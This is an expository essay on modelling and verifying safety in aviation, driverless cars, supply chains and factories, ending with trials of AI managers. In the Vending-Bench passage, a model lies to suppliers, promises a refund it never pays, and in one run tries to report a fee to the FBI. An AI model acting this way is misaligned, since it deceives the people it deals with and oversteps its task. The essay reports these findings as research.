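A specification can also move down this list as the task covers a longer period. A robot making one delivery can treat the tide as fixed, but a company that promises deliveries for a year needs a tide table. If the company promises them for twenty years, it also needs to know who will pay to maintain the bridge.

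## Sharing airspace and roads with other people

An airline can know an aircraft's stall speed to within a few knots and still not know which runway the aircraft will land on. The operator of any flight has to allow for other aircraft, including light ones that are not in contact with a controller. Controllers may change the route, height or runway at short notice, and pilots may mishear them or respond late. A thunderstorm over Rome can send thirty flights to Naples, which may not have room for them all. Somebody may be flying a drone near either airport. These examples make up the first half of the counter-reply to the engineers, which is that operating an aircraft involves far more of the world than flying it does.

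People are also harder to model than air in one respect, because they react to each other. If two pilots on a collision course both dive, they may still collide, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping to the same side. But to prevent collisions, engineers only need to predict whether two aircraft will come too close in the next minute or so. They have built a task model for this that includes the pilots.

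### How ACAS X chooses an order

Airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS II, which uses radio replies from nearby aircraft to estimate when the aircraft will meet. It first gives a traffic advisory, a spoken warning to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it gives a resolution advisory, an order to climb, descend, not climb, or not descend. When both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate by radio to give opposite orders.

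The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, has developed a successor called ACAS X. Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS by hand, whereas a computer calculates those of ACAS X from a model and a list of costs. In the basic version for airliners, the model's state consists of:

- the difference in height between the two aircraft
- the vertical speed of each
- the time until they are closest horizontally
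- the order now in force, and whether the pilot has started to follow it

The model leaves out the weather, the flight plans and everything about the people in the other cockpit. It treats the other aircraft's changes in vertical speed as random. It assumes that a pilot takes about five seconds on average to respond to a first order, and then accelerates vertically at a quarter of *g*.

Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, 20 seconds from meeting, when one is told to climb at 25 feet a second. If its pilot responds after five seconds, it will be about 340 feet above the other aircraft when they meet, but if the pilot takes 15 seconds, it will be only 86 feet above. That is a near collision, usually defined as less than 100 feet (about 30 metres) of vertical separation and less than 500 feet of horizontal separation.

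Each order also carries a penalty. Without one, the best policy would be to order a manoeuvre whenever two aircraft were anywhere near each other, and pilots would soon stop trusting the system. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a near collision and 0.01 for an order. If the chance of a near collision is 0.5% without an order and 0.1% with one, the expected penalty is 0.005 for staying silent and 0.011 for giving the order, so the system waits. A few seconds later the chances may be 3% and 0.3%. The expected penalties are then 0.03 and 0.013, so the system tells the pilot to climb. If the penalty per order were 0.001, the system would have given the order the first time.

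To find these figures for every situation, the computer starts at the moment when the aircraft meet and works backwards. At that moment the penalty is 1 if they are less than 100 feet apart in height and 0 if not. One second earlier, for each state and each possible order, the computer adds the penalty for the order to the average penalty of the states that could follow. It records the result, steps back another second and repeats. With 40 height differences, 25 vertical speeds for each aircraft, 40 seconds and 10 orders, the table would have 10 million entries. This slow computation happens on the ground, years before the flight. In flight, the system only has to measure the state, look up the nearest entries and choose the order with the lowest penalty.

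### What the proofs cover

A table with millions of entries is too large to check by eye. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues worked out mathematically when an order is safe and used a theorem prover to check their reasoning. An order counts as safe if the pilot will never need another one. Their first theorem, restated in *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), is that the aircraft will never collide if they start in a position where the current order is safe and the system only ever changes it to another order that is safe from where they are at that point.

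The theorem depends on assumptions about how quickly the pilot reacts and how hard the aircraft accelerates. It also covers only systems that give safe orders, so Jeannin and colleagues compared their safe regions with the actual ACAS X table. They found counterexamples, states in which the table's order could lead to a near collision even if the pilot followed it as assumed. In some of these states, a later order could still keep the aircraft apart, so the team extended the proof to allow for later orders. They also passed their findings to the developers, who were still revising the table.

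The first proofs also assumed that the other aircraft would keep flying straight. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) treats the encounter as a game against a pilot who may turn, climb or descend, and gives conditions under which some manoeuvre always avoids a collision. Like the braking calculation, this approach assumes the worst case, here about what the other pilot will do.

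For drones, engineers compressed a version of the table into 45 small neural networks. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that some of these networks behaved as intended in certain situations, such as when an intruder was directly ahead and approaching. They also found that one network, which was supposed to either keep ordering a gentle left turn or give no order, did neither for some inputs.

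### Opposite orders over Überlingen

The proofs assume that the pilot will obey. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were approaching each other at the same altitude over Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was watching two screens while his colleague rested. Technicians had shut down his main telephone lines and part of his collision warning system for maintenance. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to call him, but couldn't get through.

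The air traffic controller noticed that the two aircraft were on a collision course 43 seconds before they collided, and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the onboard collision avoidance system, TCAS, issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller's instruction and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

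TCAS had estimated the positions and speeds well enough, and its orders would have kept the aircraft apart. But its model had no variable for a controller, and the controller didn't know what TCAS had ordered. The rules on whether to obey TCAS or the controller were incomplete and partly contradictory. TCAS could in principle have reversed its orders when the Tupolev failed to climb, but only a later version of the software does this when two aircraft stay at nearly the same height.

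After the accident, international rules made clear that pilots must follow a TCAS order even if a controller contradicts it, and that controllers must stop giving instructions to an aircraft once its crew report such an order. TCAS didn't need a model of controllers' behavior, because the rules kept them from intervening in the last few seconds before a possible collision.

### Seventy-five feet over the Potomac

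On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026) gave Congress the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which she chairs.

The helicopter was following a charted route down the Potomac with a maximum height of 200 feet. A helicopter at that height over the east bank would pass about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal approach to runway 33. Army standards let pilots stray 100 feet from their intended height, and the permitted errors in an altimeter can add up to more than 100 feet. A helicopter could therefore be 200 feet too high, and 125 feet above the airliner's path, without anyone breaking a standard. Between January 2024 and January 2025, 260 of 523 helicopter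 flights on that part of the route exceeded the maximum at some point. The collision happened at 278 feet. The crew's altimeter probably showed about 100 feet less, so they thought they were within the limit.

Controllers mostly kept helicopters and airliners apart by visual separation, in which the helicopter's pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it. That night the instructor pilot reported the jet in sight almost at once, though it was one of several points of light near the horizon. The NTSB thinks he picked the wrong one. The controller had asked the jet to switch from runway 1 to runway 33, but the instructor probably expected traffic for runway 1, because only 5% to 7% of northbound arrivals landed on runway 33. The controller said the jet was "circling", but radio interference kept the helicopter's crew from hearing that word. Seventeen seconds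 before the collision, he told them to pass behind the jet, but somebody in the helicopter pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds and blocked most of the instruction.

Two automatic systems gave warnings. The controller's conflict alert sounded, but the NTSB cites estimates that 81% to 87% of such alerts are nuisance alerts, and it had sounded often that evening. In the jet, TCAS gave a traffic advisory about 19 seconds before the collision, but the airline had trained its crews not to manoeuvre on an advisory alone. TCAS did not issue a command to climb because it suppresses these commands for descending aircraft below 900 feet, where they would produce too many false alarms.

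ACAS X has the same height limit. In the NTSB's simulations of the accident, it gave the traffic advisory about eight seconds earlier but still gave no order. When the investigators lowered the limit to 300 feet, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90%. The designers of both systems had accepted some missed collisions near the ground in exchange for fewer false alarms, and this flight was below the height limit they chose.

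People could have recognized the danger without predicting that evening's chain of events, which would have been very hard. Radar records from 2018 to February 2025 contain 348 cases in which a helicopter on these routes came within 500 feet of an airliner. An automatic system had flagged 874 risky events around the airport in about three years, and FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near collision. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) attributes the collision to failures in airspace design, oversight and risk management by the FAA and the Army.

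Both accidents support the counter-reply on breadth, because a perfect model of lift and drag would not have helped with a blocked radio call or a controller with no working telephone. But in March 2025 the FAA removed that stretch of the Washington helicopter route from the charts, a remedy that didn't require a model of radio calls either.

### Rules in place of predictions

Pilots and controllers follow rules that make them easier to predict. In most of the world, aircraft flying east cruise at odd thousands of feet and aircraft flying west at even thousands. Two airliners cruising in opposite directions along the same route therefore pass at least 1,000 feet apart vertically, and neither crew needs to know where the other is going.

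Rules can also replace predictions of how an aircraft will perform. When one aircraft descends through the height of another that crosses its path, a controller who wants to predict whether they will be far enough apart needs to know how fast the first will descend, which depends on its weight, the wind and its airline's habits. Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, tested predictions of this rate on a week of Boeing 737-800 flights. The standard model was wrong by an average of 1,009 feet a minute, and their own model, trained on past flights, by 566. Over two minutes, an error of 566 feet a minute would exceed the 1,000 feet that controllers must keep between aircraft.

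So British instructors teach controllers not to depend on the descent rate. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) explains that trainees must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Their instructions must preserve this separation even if they give no further ones. In the example, the controller tells the first aircraft to stop its descent 1,000 feet above the second until they have passed. The aircraft stay separated however fast the first one descends, and even if the radio fails. The controller relies only on the pilot levelling off and the altimeters working.

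Separate routes further reduce the number of pairs of aircraft that someone has to watch. About 90 seconds before the Washington collision, the controller was responsible for seven aeroplanes and five helicopters. Those twelve aircraft make 66 pairs, 35 of which pair a helicopter with an aeroplane. If the routes had kept helicopters and aeroplanes a safe height apart, nobody would have had to watch those 35 pairs. Some army pilots thought the charted heights provided this separation.

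Fuel rules do the same for the weather. An airliner usually has to carry enough fuel to reach its destination, fly on to another airport and then circle for at least half an hour, so the crew can leave for Rome without knowing whether a storm will close the airport there. The rule gives less protection when the same storm diverts thirty flights at once, because the spare half hour doesn't allow for delays caused by the other flights.

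Regulators are writing similar rules for drones. Under European Union rules that took effect in 2023, countries can set up zones called U-space. To fly in one, a drone operator submits each flight in advance as a series of boxes in the air, each with a start and end time. A service provider approves the flight only if its boxes don't overlap with those of any flight a provider has already approved. A drone in the middle of a box 100 metres wide can be blown 20 metres sideways and still be inside it. Crewed aircraft that enter the zone without being under air traffic control have to broadcast their position. In August 2025 the FAA proposed comparable rules for drones that fly out of their operator's sight. These drones would have to stay below 400 feet and give way to aircraft that broadcast their position.

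Alternatively, each drone can work out what the others will do. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) tests language models as pilots of small drones in simulated traffic. Without special training, the models rarely completed a flight without a near collision.

Rules help only with people who follow them. In December 2018, reported drone sightings near London's Gatwick Airport stopped flights for more than a day and disrupted travel for about 140,000 passengers. The police never found an operator. Closing the runway kept aircraft safe without having to predict what a drone would do, but an airport can't do this routinely.

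### Trials of AI controllers

Researchers have tried for more than fifty years to have computers control air traffic, which should be possible if rules restrict the traffic enough for a simple model. Carvell and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that existing tools warn controllers of conflicts and predict flight paths, but none makes the decisions. By October, though, the American government was introducing an AI tool for air traffic control at Washington-area airports. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) describes the government's efforts to reassure a sceptical member of Congress.

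The British trials are unusually informative because the AI systems take an exam designed for people. Project Bluebird is a partnership between NATS, which runs most of Britain's air traffic control, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. NATS trainees take a five-month basic course with simulator exams set in fictional airspace, and the researchers rebuilt those exams for machines. Each AI system controls traffic in three new half-hour exercises while instructors watch and write reports, and a separate assessor decides the grades.

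The team tested two systems. Hawk follows rules based on interviews with controllers, while Falcon searches for the most efficient set of safe flight paths.

The assessor graded four skills: keeping aircraft safe, instructing them effectively, planning ahead, and handing them over to neighbouring sectors as agreed. In January 2025, Falcon passed only the handover assessment, and Hawk failed all four. The team then revised Hawk's rules, and in August Hawk passed everything except safety.

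The assessors' comments record no case in which either system let two aircraft come too close. Hawk still failed on safety, because it gave one unsafe instruction and on six occasions kept aircraft apart without ensuring that they would stay apart. Its predictions had been right, but they could have been wrong if a pilot had responded late or the wind had been stronger. The assessors required something close to a guarantee, and a trainee who did the same as Hawk would also be likely to fail.

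Pepper and colleagues can simulate all 32 sectors of the London Area Control Centre's airspace about ten times faster than real time, and a single sector fifty times faster, so speed did not limit their tests. But the tests were narrow. The simulator passes instructions straight to the aircraft, so the AI never uses a radio. The AI also doesn't have to negotiate with neighbouring controllers or handle aircraft without a working transponder. Pepper and colleagues leave rare events such as radio failures and intruders in the airspace to future work. An AI system could therefore pass the tests without encountering a garbled word or a blocked instruction, both of which contributed to the Washington collision.

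Aerospace America describes Bluebird's next step as an experiment, planned for 2026, in which an AI system would receive the real-time positions of live traffic. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) calls this a shadow trial, in which the system follows real traffic without controlling it. The trial would show how the system handles ordinary days, but not how pilots would react to its instructions, because they wouldn't receive any.

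### Driverless cars and a closed freeway

Roads have rules too, but the margins are much smaller. On a country road, two cars can pass each other at a combined 160 km/h with less than two metres between them. A driverless car has to assume that other drivers will mostly stay in their lanes, because if it had to allow for every possible swerve, it could never use the road.

In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, turned such assumptions into formulas. In a simplified version, two cars are travelling at the same speed *v*. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond and then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the front car can't brake harder than *B*. The rear car needs a gap of

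d = vρ + v²/(2b) − v²/(2B)

If two cars are travelling at 30 metres a second, and the rear car takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s² while the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the gap between them must be about 34 metres. If the front car could stop instantly, its braking distance would be zero and the gap would have to be 90 metres. A car that keeps gaps calculated this way shouldn't cause a crash as long as the assumptions hold, although somebody else can still drive into it.

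California barred Waymo, which runs the largest American fleet of driverless taxis, from its freeways on 11 November 2026. Six days earlier, three Waymo taxis had driven into a stretch of Highway 101 that was closed for construction, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes a second incident, on Highway 280, in which a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones, which had continued despite earlier corrections and restrictions. Waymo replied that there were no injuries or collisions on Highway 101, and it paused its freeway rides in other states as well. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of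 Incidents* (Potter) notes that this was the company's second freeway halt of the year.

Cars subject to a ban like this can still drive at least as well as people on average, because rare situations barely change an average over many miles. Suppose a driverless fleet covers 270 million miles, and human drivers would have had one injury crash per million miles, or 270 in total. If the fleet has 82% fewer, it has about 49. Suppose also that one mile in 100,000 runs past a freeway closure, and that the cars are a hundred times as dangerous there as a human driver is on average. Those 2,700 miles would add about 0.3 crashes, and the fleet would still have 82% fewer than human drivers. Incidents like the one on Highway 101 wouldn't change the figure, because it counts only crashes with injuries.

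The conditions also differ, because Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in late 2025 and most of its driverless miles were probably on other roads. Those miles are better evidence about city streets than about freeways. Even 270 million miles would be too few to compare fatal crashes precisely, since American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, or about three over that distance.

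Closures and police traffic breaks are also difficult because they suspend the rules that normally make other people predictable. A car's map may show an open lane where there are now workers on foot. Drivers may usually overtake a slow vehicle, but an officer who weaves across the lanes to hold back traffic is telling everyone to stay behind. Most human drivers understand this even if they have never seen it done. Because all the cars run much the same software, one may repeat another's mistake, as three did on Highway 101.

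A car therefore has to notice when its assumptions no longer hold. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that predicting what usually happens differs from showing that a system is still within the conditions it was tested in. A row of cones should be an easy sign to recognise, and Waymo's cars presumably recognise most of them, but the regulator wanted evidence about the ones they miss.

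Until Waymo can supply that evidence, the ban narrows the task. The cars can still take passengers across San Francisco on city streets, but a trip to the airport takes longer.

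## Keeping supply chains and factories running

Keeping an airline going is an open task. A collision avoidance system has to look about a minute ahead, but an airline's buyers and repair shops have to plan months ahead. An engine part can take a year to arrive, and by then its maker may have gone bankrupt. A mechanic may fit the part badly, or a dealer may lie about where it came from.

Companies have models for much of this work, and the standard ones are simple. They use records of what usually happens, so they don't have to represent its causes.

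### Wear, repairs and spare parts

Engineers often describe how parts wear out with the Weibull distribution, which gives the chance that a part is still working at age *t*:

R(t) = e^(−(t/η)^β)

Here η is the age by which 63% of the parts have failed, and β describes how the risk of failure changes with age. When β is 1, an old part is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one, but when β is above 1, the risk grows with age. Suppose a bearing has an η of 10,000 hours and a β of 3. After 1,000 hours of use, it has a 0.7% chance of failing in the next 1,000. After 8,000 hours, the chance is 20%. An airline that replaces every bearing at 5,000 hours will avoid most failures without knowing about the cracks in each one.

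Failure rates can account for human mistakes without a model of the people who make them. Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap of United Airlines reported in 1978 that 68% of the types of aircraft component they studied were most likely to fail soon after installation. Only 11% would have benefited from being replaced at a fixed age. Some of the early failures presumably came from bad installation, so the failure rates include the effects of mechanics' mistakes.

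Multiplying failure rates gives a misleading result when the failures aren't independent. In May 1983, mechanics fitted new metal-chip detectors to the oil systems of all three engines on an Eastern Air Lines jet and left the sealing rings off every one. All three engines lost their oil on the way from Miami to Nassau. The crew shut one down and the other two stopped, but the crew restarted the first and landed in Miami. If each engine fails on one flight in 10,000 and the failures are independent, all three will fail on one flight in a trillion. That calculation didn't apply here because the mechanics had made the same mistake on every engine. Airlines that fly twin-engine aircraft far from any airport now avoid having the same mechanic do the same job on both engines, which is much easier than predicting a mechanic's mistakes.

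A repair shop also has to decide when to order more parts. The usual rule is to reorder when the stock falls to

s = dL + zσ√L

where *d* is the average weekly demand, *L* is the delivery time in weeks, σ is the standard deviation of weekly demand, and *z* sets how cautious the shop wants to be. Suppose the shop uses 4 fuel pumps a week on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and delivery takes 9 weeks. For a 95% chance that the stock lasts until the delivery, *z* is 1.645, so the shop should reorder at 36 + 1.645 × 2 × 3, or about 46 pumps. The last 10 are a safety margin, which planners call safety stock. If the delivery time also varies, with a standard deviation of 3 weeks, the safety stock has to rise to 22.

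The formula doesn't account for the supplier's bankruptcy. If the shop needs 26 weeks to find and approve another supplier, 46 pumps will run out in less than 12 weeks. A stock of 104 pumps would last the full 26 weeks, but few shops could afford to hold that many weeks' supply of every part.

Drug makers work in much the same way, according to HASH/ARIA's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*, a report on research that ARIA funded. HASH, a software start-up, interviewed more than 80 supply chain professionals at over 40 companies in 2025. The companies absorb uncertainty with safety stock and padded delivery times, which are costly. Their planners also correct the software by hand for things it doesn't account for, such as pandemic years that distort a forecast or a tariff that nobody has entered yet.

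### How stock rules amplify a small change

The rules companies use to decide how much stock to hold can themselves cause large swings in orders. Each company's model takes incoming orders as given, although they come from another company that follows a similar rule. Suppose a shop, a wholesaler and a manufacturer each keep two weeks' stock, based on the latest week's orders, and every delivery arrives immediately. Sales to customers then rise from 100 boxes a week to 110 and stay there.

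| Week | Sales to customers | Shop's order | Wholesaler's order | Manufacturer's order for materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 130 | 190 | 370 |
| 3 | 110 | 110 | 70 | 0 |
| 4 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 20 |
| 5 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |

In week 2 the shop orders 130 boxes, 110 to replace those it sold and 20 to add to its stock. The wholesaler sees orders rise by 30, adds 60 to its own stock and orders 190. The manufacturer orders 370, and a week later it orders nothing. Real deliveries take time, which usually makes the swings larger and longer.

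This is called the bullwhip effect. Procter & Gamble noticed it in orders for nappies, which babies use at a very steady rate. The three companies could reduce it by all basing their stock on the shop's sales. The manufacturer would then order 170 in week 2 and 110 from then on. This requires only one extra number, the shop's sales, but the shop has to be willing to share it. HASH lists partners who can't or won't share data among the main obstacles to its own work.

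### Forged papers for engine parts

AOG Technics, a London dealer, sold parts for the CFM56, the engine on many Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s. Its director, Jose Zamora Yrala, forged the certificates that show where a part came from and that it is fit to fly. According to Britain's Serious Fraud Office, the company sold more than 60,000 parts. In June 2023, engineers at the Portuguese airline TAP noticed that a part documented as new showed signs of wear. They asked Safran, one of the engine's two makers, which found that the certificate was forged. Airlines in several countries then had to ground aircraft and search their engines. Zamora Yrala pleaded guilty to fraudulent trading in December 2025, and a court sentenced him to four years and eight months in prison.

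A better model of the engine would not have protected the airlines, because they would have entered false information about the part. If a dealer sells the bearing from the earlier example as new when it already has 7,000 hours of use, the airline will calculate a 0.1% chance of failure in the next 1,000 hours, when the actual chance is 16%. The engineers in Lisbon discovered the fraud by looking at the part.

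### The loose wire and the Key Bridge

The container ship *Dali* was leaving Baltimore early on 26 March 2024 when it lost electrical power twice within a few minutes. It drifted into a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge, and the bridge collapsed, killing six road workers.

The NTSB traced the first blackout to one loose wire among thousands. A misplaced label had kept the wire's end from going fully into a spring clamp, and the connection eventually failed, which opened a circuit breaker. The second blackout happened because the generators ran short of fuel. The crew had been feeding them with a pump meant for flushing fuel lines, and it didn't restart by itself after the first blackout.

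The bridge's owner, the Maryland Transportation Authority, had never calculated the risk of a collapse from a ship strike, although American highway officials had published a method in 1991. The NTSB did the calculation afterwards and found a risk almost 30 times the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for important bridges. That is nearly 0.3% a year, or about 14% over 50 years. The method uses the number, size and speed of the ships, how often ships in general go off course, and the strength of the piers. This rough model leaves out the ship's wiring, but it would have shown that the piers needed protection, even though nobody could have predicted this particular accident from the ship's drawings.

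The collapse also became a test case in the debate about proofs. Before the NTSB had published its findings, a critic of Omohundro's proposals listed what has to go right. Engineers have to design a safe ship, managers have to approve it without removing safety features, and the shipyard has to build it as drawn. The operator then has to follow the manuals, and nothing unforeseen can happen in the ship's lifetime. All of this has to hold for some 60,000 ships. The critic thought proof could help with the design, but that most failures happen because one of the other conditions isn't met.

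Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five conditions fails badly enough to destroy a bridge for one ship in 100,000. About 3 of the 60,000 ships would then destroy a bridge, and perfect designs would reduce that only to 2.4. The critic also considered whether insurers could use proven risk figures to make owners more careful, but pointed out that insurers already employ people to estimate these risks.

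The NTSB's findings mostly support the critic. The label was an installation mistake, and the operator chose the pump. The design deserves some blame too, since one loose wire shouldn't be able to black out a ship that size.

### Records that nobody can forge

Omohundro agreed with the critic about today's world, where people can falsify inspections, and proposed extending proof to the other steps. He expects robots to take over much physical work and every physical system to have a digital twin, a computer model that tracks its current state. Formal rules could then cover raw materials, manufacture, supply, operation and maintenance, and a port could check the history of a ship's generators. He also asked why the *Dali* had no anchor that drops automatically when the systems fail, and why it wasn't being guided by tugboats, which would probably have prevented the collapse even without formal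 proofs.

Part of the technology for such records already exists. A manufacturer can sign a part's record with a secret number, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public one. If a dealer changes a single date, the check fails. Zamora Yrala's forgeries would also have failed, because he didn't have the manufacturers' secret numbers.

But the signature protects only the record. A dealer can still sell a worn bearing with the genuine record of a new one, unless the bearing carries a mark that is hard to copy, and many small parts carry no individual mark. Records made in good faith can also be wrong. In 2023 the engine maker Pratt & Whitney disclosed that contaminated metal powder had gone into engine discs it had made over several years, though the discs and their papers were genuine. Good records still helped the company work out which engines to inspect.

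The *Dali*'s two faults show where such records help. A sensor that reports which pump is running could have revealed the flushing pump to anyone who compared its report with the approved arrangement. For the wire, an electrician would probably have signed in good faith that it was connected, so the record wouldn't have been much use unless somebody had tested the connection, for example with a heat-sensing camera.

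### Three factories as tests

Sceptics of guaranteed safe AI have named factories that would change their minds. One found it implausible that anyone could build and run a provably safe robot factory under Dalrymple's early plan, and considered such a factory close to the minimum a useful AI must manage. The same sceptic described disagreeing with Dalrymple about whether AI systems from before mid-2024 could run a Tesla factory on their own for a year at more than a tenth of its normal productivity.

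Dalrymple had suggested training an AI only on data that would be just as likely in a universe with different physics and no humans. Another critic, using the example of a chip plant, replied that an AI has to know today's plants in great detail to design faster chips. A truly general AI would also buy the land, negotiate with suppliers and apply for permits. The critic argued that an AI that knew nothing about our world could do a few narrow parts of this work at best.

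The robot factory may be the easiest of these, depending on the specification. The Japanese company FANUC has robots that build other robots, reportedly for up to 30 days without supervision. If the specification is only that no robot moves while somebody is inside the fence, engineers can make opening the gate cut the power, and a proof has to cover the gate, the wiring and the brakes. But the sceptic had in mind a factory designed by a superhuman AI, and its robots could do harm after leaving the building. Ruling that out requires a model of every place the robots might go.

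The car factory tests whether an AI can keep solving new problems. Suppose the plant needs 1,000 deliveries a day and each has a 99.9% chance of arriving on time. On average, one delivery a day will be late, and only 37% of days will have no late deliveries. Over 250 working days, the AI would have to deal with about 250 late deliveries, often by persuading somebody to act. Producing a tenth of the normal output leaves a lot of slack, so the test isn't unfair. No car maker has announced a trial of this kind.

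### ARIA's attempt

ARIA originally planned to answer such doubts by demonstrating AI that performed better and more reliably than existing operations in at least one narrow field. The candidates included supply chains and electricity grids. It also wanted some organisation to keep using such a system in its everyday work. ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million to ten teams for the first phase of applications, with £8.4 million to follow in a second.

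HASH leads the supply chain project. The programme's online notebook, ARIA SgAI Notebook, argues that supply chains suit the method because many of the safety rules are concrete. In its example, a vaccine shipment is delayed and getting warmer. The AI may look for the cheapest way to save the shipment, but it must never deliver a batch that has failed or still needs a quality check.

Suppose the vaccine must stay below 8 °C. It is at 6 °C and warming by 0.2 °C an hour, so it has 10 hours left. The planned route takes between 7 and 12 hours, and a cold store is 3 hours away. A verifier would reject the route and accept the cold store, where the vaccine would arrive at 6.6 °C.

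It is hard to know that the route never takes more than 12 hours. HASH found that customs clearance times vary widely between countries. If the model also allows for a border strike, the upper limit could be several days, and the verifier would reject almost every long journey. Rules can also conflict. HASH's example of a safety specification includes getting critical medicines to patients on time, but if the only batch in a region is waiting for a quality check, no plan can satisfy both rules. People have to decide beforehand which rule takes priority.

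HASH writes its models as Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places. A token might stand for a batch of vaccine, and the places for a lorry, a warehouse and quarantine. ARIA SgAI Notebook's *SDCPNs* (2026) describes an extended version in which tokens carry data that can change while they wait, and events happen after random delays. The chance that a delivery van breaks down, for example, can depend on its age and the time since its last service, much as in the Weibull formula.

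Getting the information the models need is the harder problem. HASH reports that some of the necessary data never leave the machine that recorded them, and that only planners know the reasons for many decisions. It therefore recommends that companies first combine their data and install tools that only monitor, then let the AI recommend actions, and automate decisions last.

Power grids look more promising, because sensors measure them constantly and their limits are mostly clear numbers. There is also money to save. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* says the British grid operator spends over £3 billion a year balancing supply and demand. But operators are reluctant to use AI because it lacks safety guarantees, according to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*, an ARIA project on controlling devices at the edge of the grid.

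Most tests of AI on grids don't prove that the AI will always stay within safety limits. In *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated grid tasks unconnected with ARIA, an AI runs 54 generators on a network of 118 connection points for a day, in half-hour steps. The AI gets a higher reward when running costs are lower, and the program records overloaded lines and shortages of reserve power as safety violations. This measures how often the AI breaks the limits in simulation. The simulated day also leaves out fuel contracts, repair crews and the years it takes to build a new line.

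ARIA then changed course, as Dalrymple explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Just before applications closed, he stopped a competition to fund a specialised machine-learning team because he expected ordinary frontier models to gain most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to its mathematical tools. It also cancelled the second phase for physical applications, although the first-phase teams could finish their work. It is funding eight cybersecurity projects, and Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration became a formally verified firewall, which could protect the internet connections that power grids and water systems now use.

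Besides the speed of AI progress, Dalrymple cited the much faster feedback in information technology. A programmer can test a firewall in an afternoon, whereas a drug maker may have to wait years to learn how well a new inventory policy works in a pandemic.

By October 2026 the supply chain project had produced interviews, a library of models, artificial data and open-source software for Petri nets. HASH had planned pilots with multinational companies for that year. ARIA had not announced that an AI was running any supply chain or grid under a mathematical guarantee. It still lists both for later, but the programme ends in 2027. Even a supporter of Dalrymple's plan, looking back after about two years, named the lack of prototypes as the biggest concern. ARIA has not yet tried the sceptics' tests, so it has not failed them.

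### Shops and cafés with an AI manager

AI systems have also been tested at running a whole business, without any guarantee that they will perform well. In February 2025 Andon Labs published Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an AI runs a vending machine. The AI starts with $500, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the site. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with $2,218 on average, compared with $844 for the one human who tried the task. But its results varied widely. In one run it treated the business as closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI.

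Vending-Bench 2, from November 2025, lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who overcharge, deliver late or go bankrupt. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, while Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. An AI told to make money can also deceive its suppliers and customers. The model falsely told suppliers that it bought from nobody else, and promised a customer a refund that it never paid.

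The benchmark measures whether an AI can keep to a plan over thousands of steps, but not how it would cope with events the benchmark's designers didn't include, such as a customer getting food poisoning.

In Anthropic's Project Vend, Claude ran a small, real shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025, and the shop's assets fell from $1,000 to under $800. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models mostly made a profit and ran branches in New York and London. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to procedures, such as making the AI look up costs and delivery times before it quoted a price.

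The AI remained easy to fool. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for future delivery until somebody pointed out that American law has banned onion futures since 1958. At the *Wall Street Journal*, reporters talked another copy into giving away its stock, including a games console. Project Vend is good evidence about how an AI bargains with real people, but mistakes had small consequences, humans stocked the shelves, and nothing in the shop needed much repair.

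Andon Labs went further in April 2026 with a café in Stockholm, where an AI manager gives instructions to human baristas. In its first weeks the manager ordered 6,000 napkins and, although the café has no stove, 120 eggs. It also applied for an outdoor seating permit with its own sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the application back. Such mistakes do little harm in a café, but the sceptics' chip plant would need hundreds of permits, and a mistake in one could stop construction for months.

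### A robot on the production line

People do the physical work in all these businesses. On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a new model for controlling robots in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. The company reported that, in a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success.

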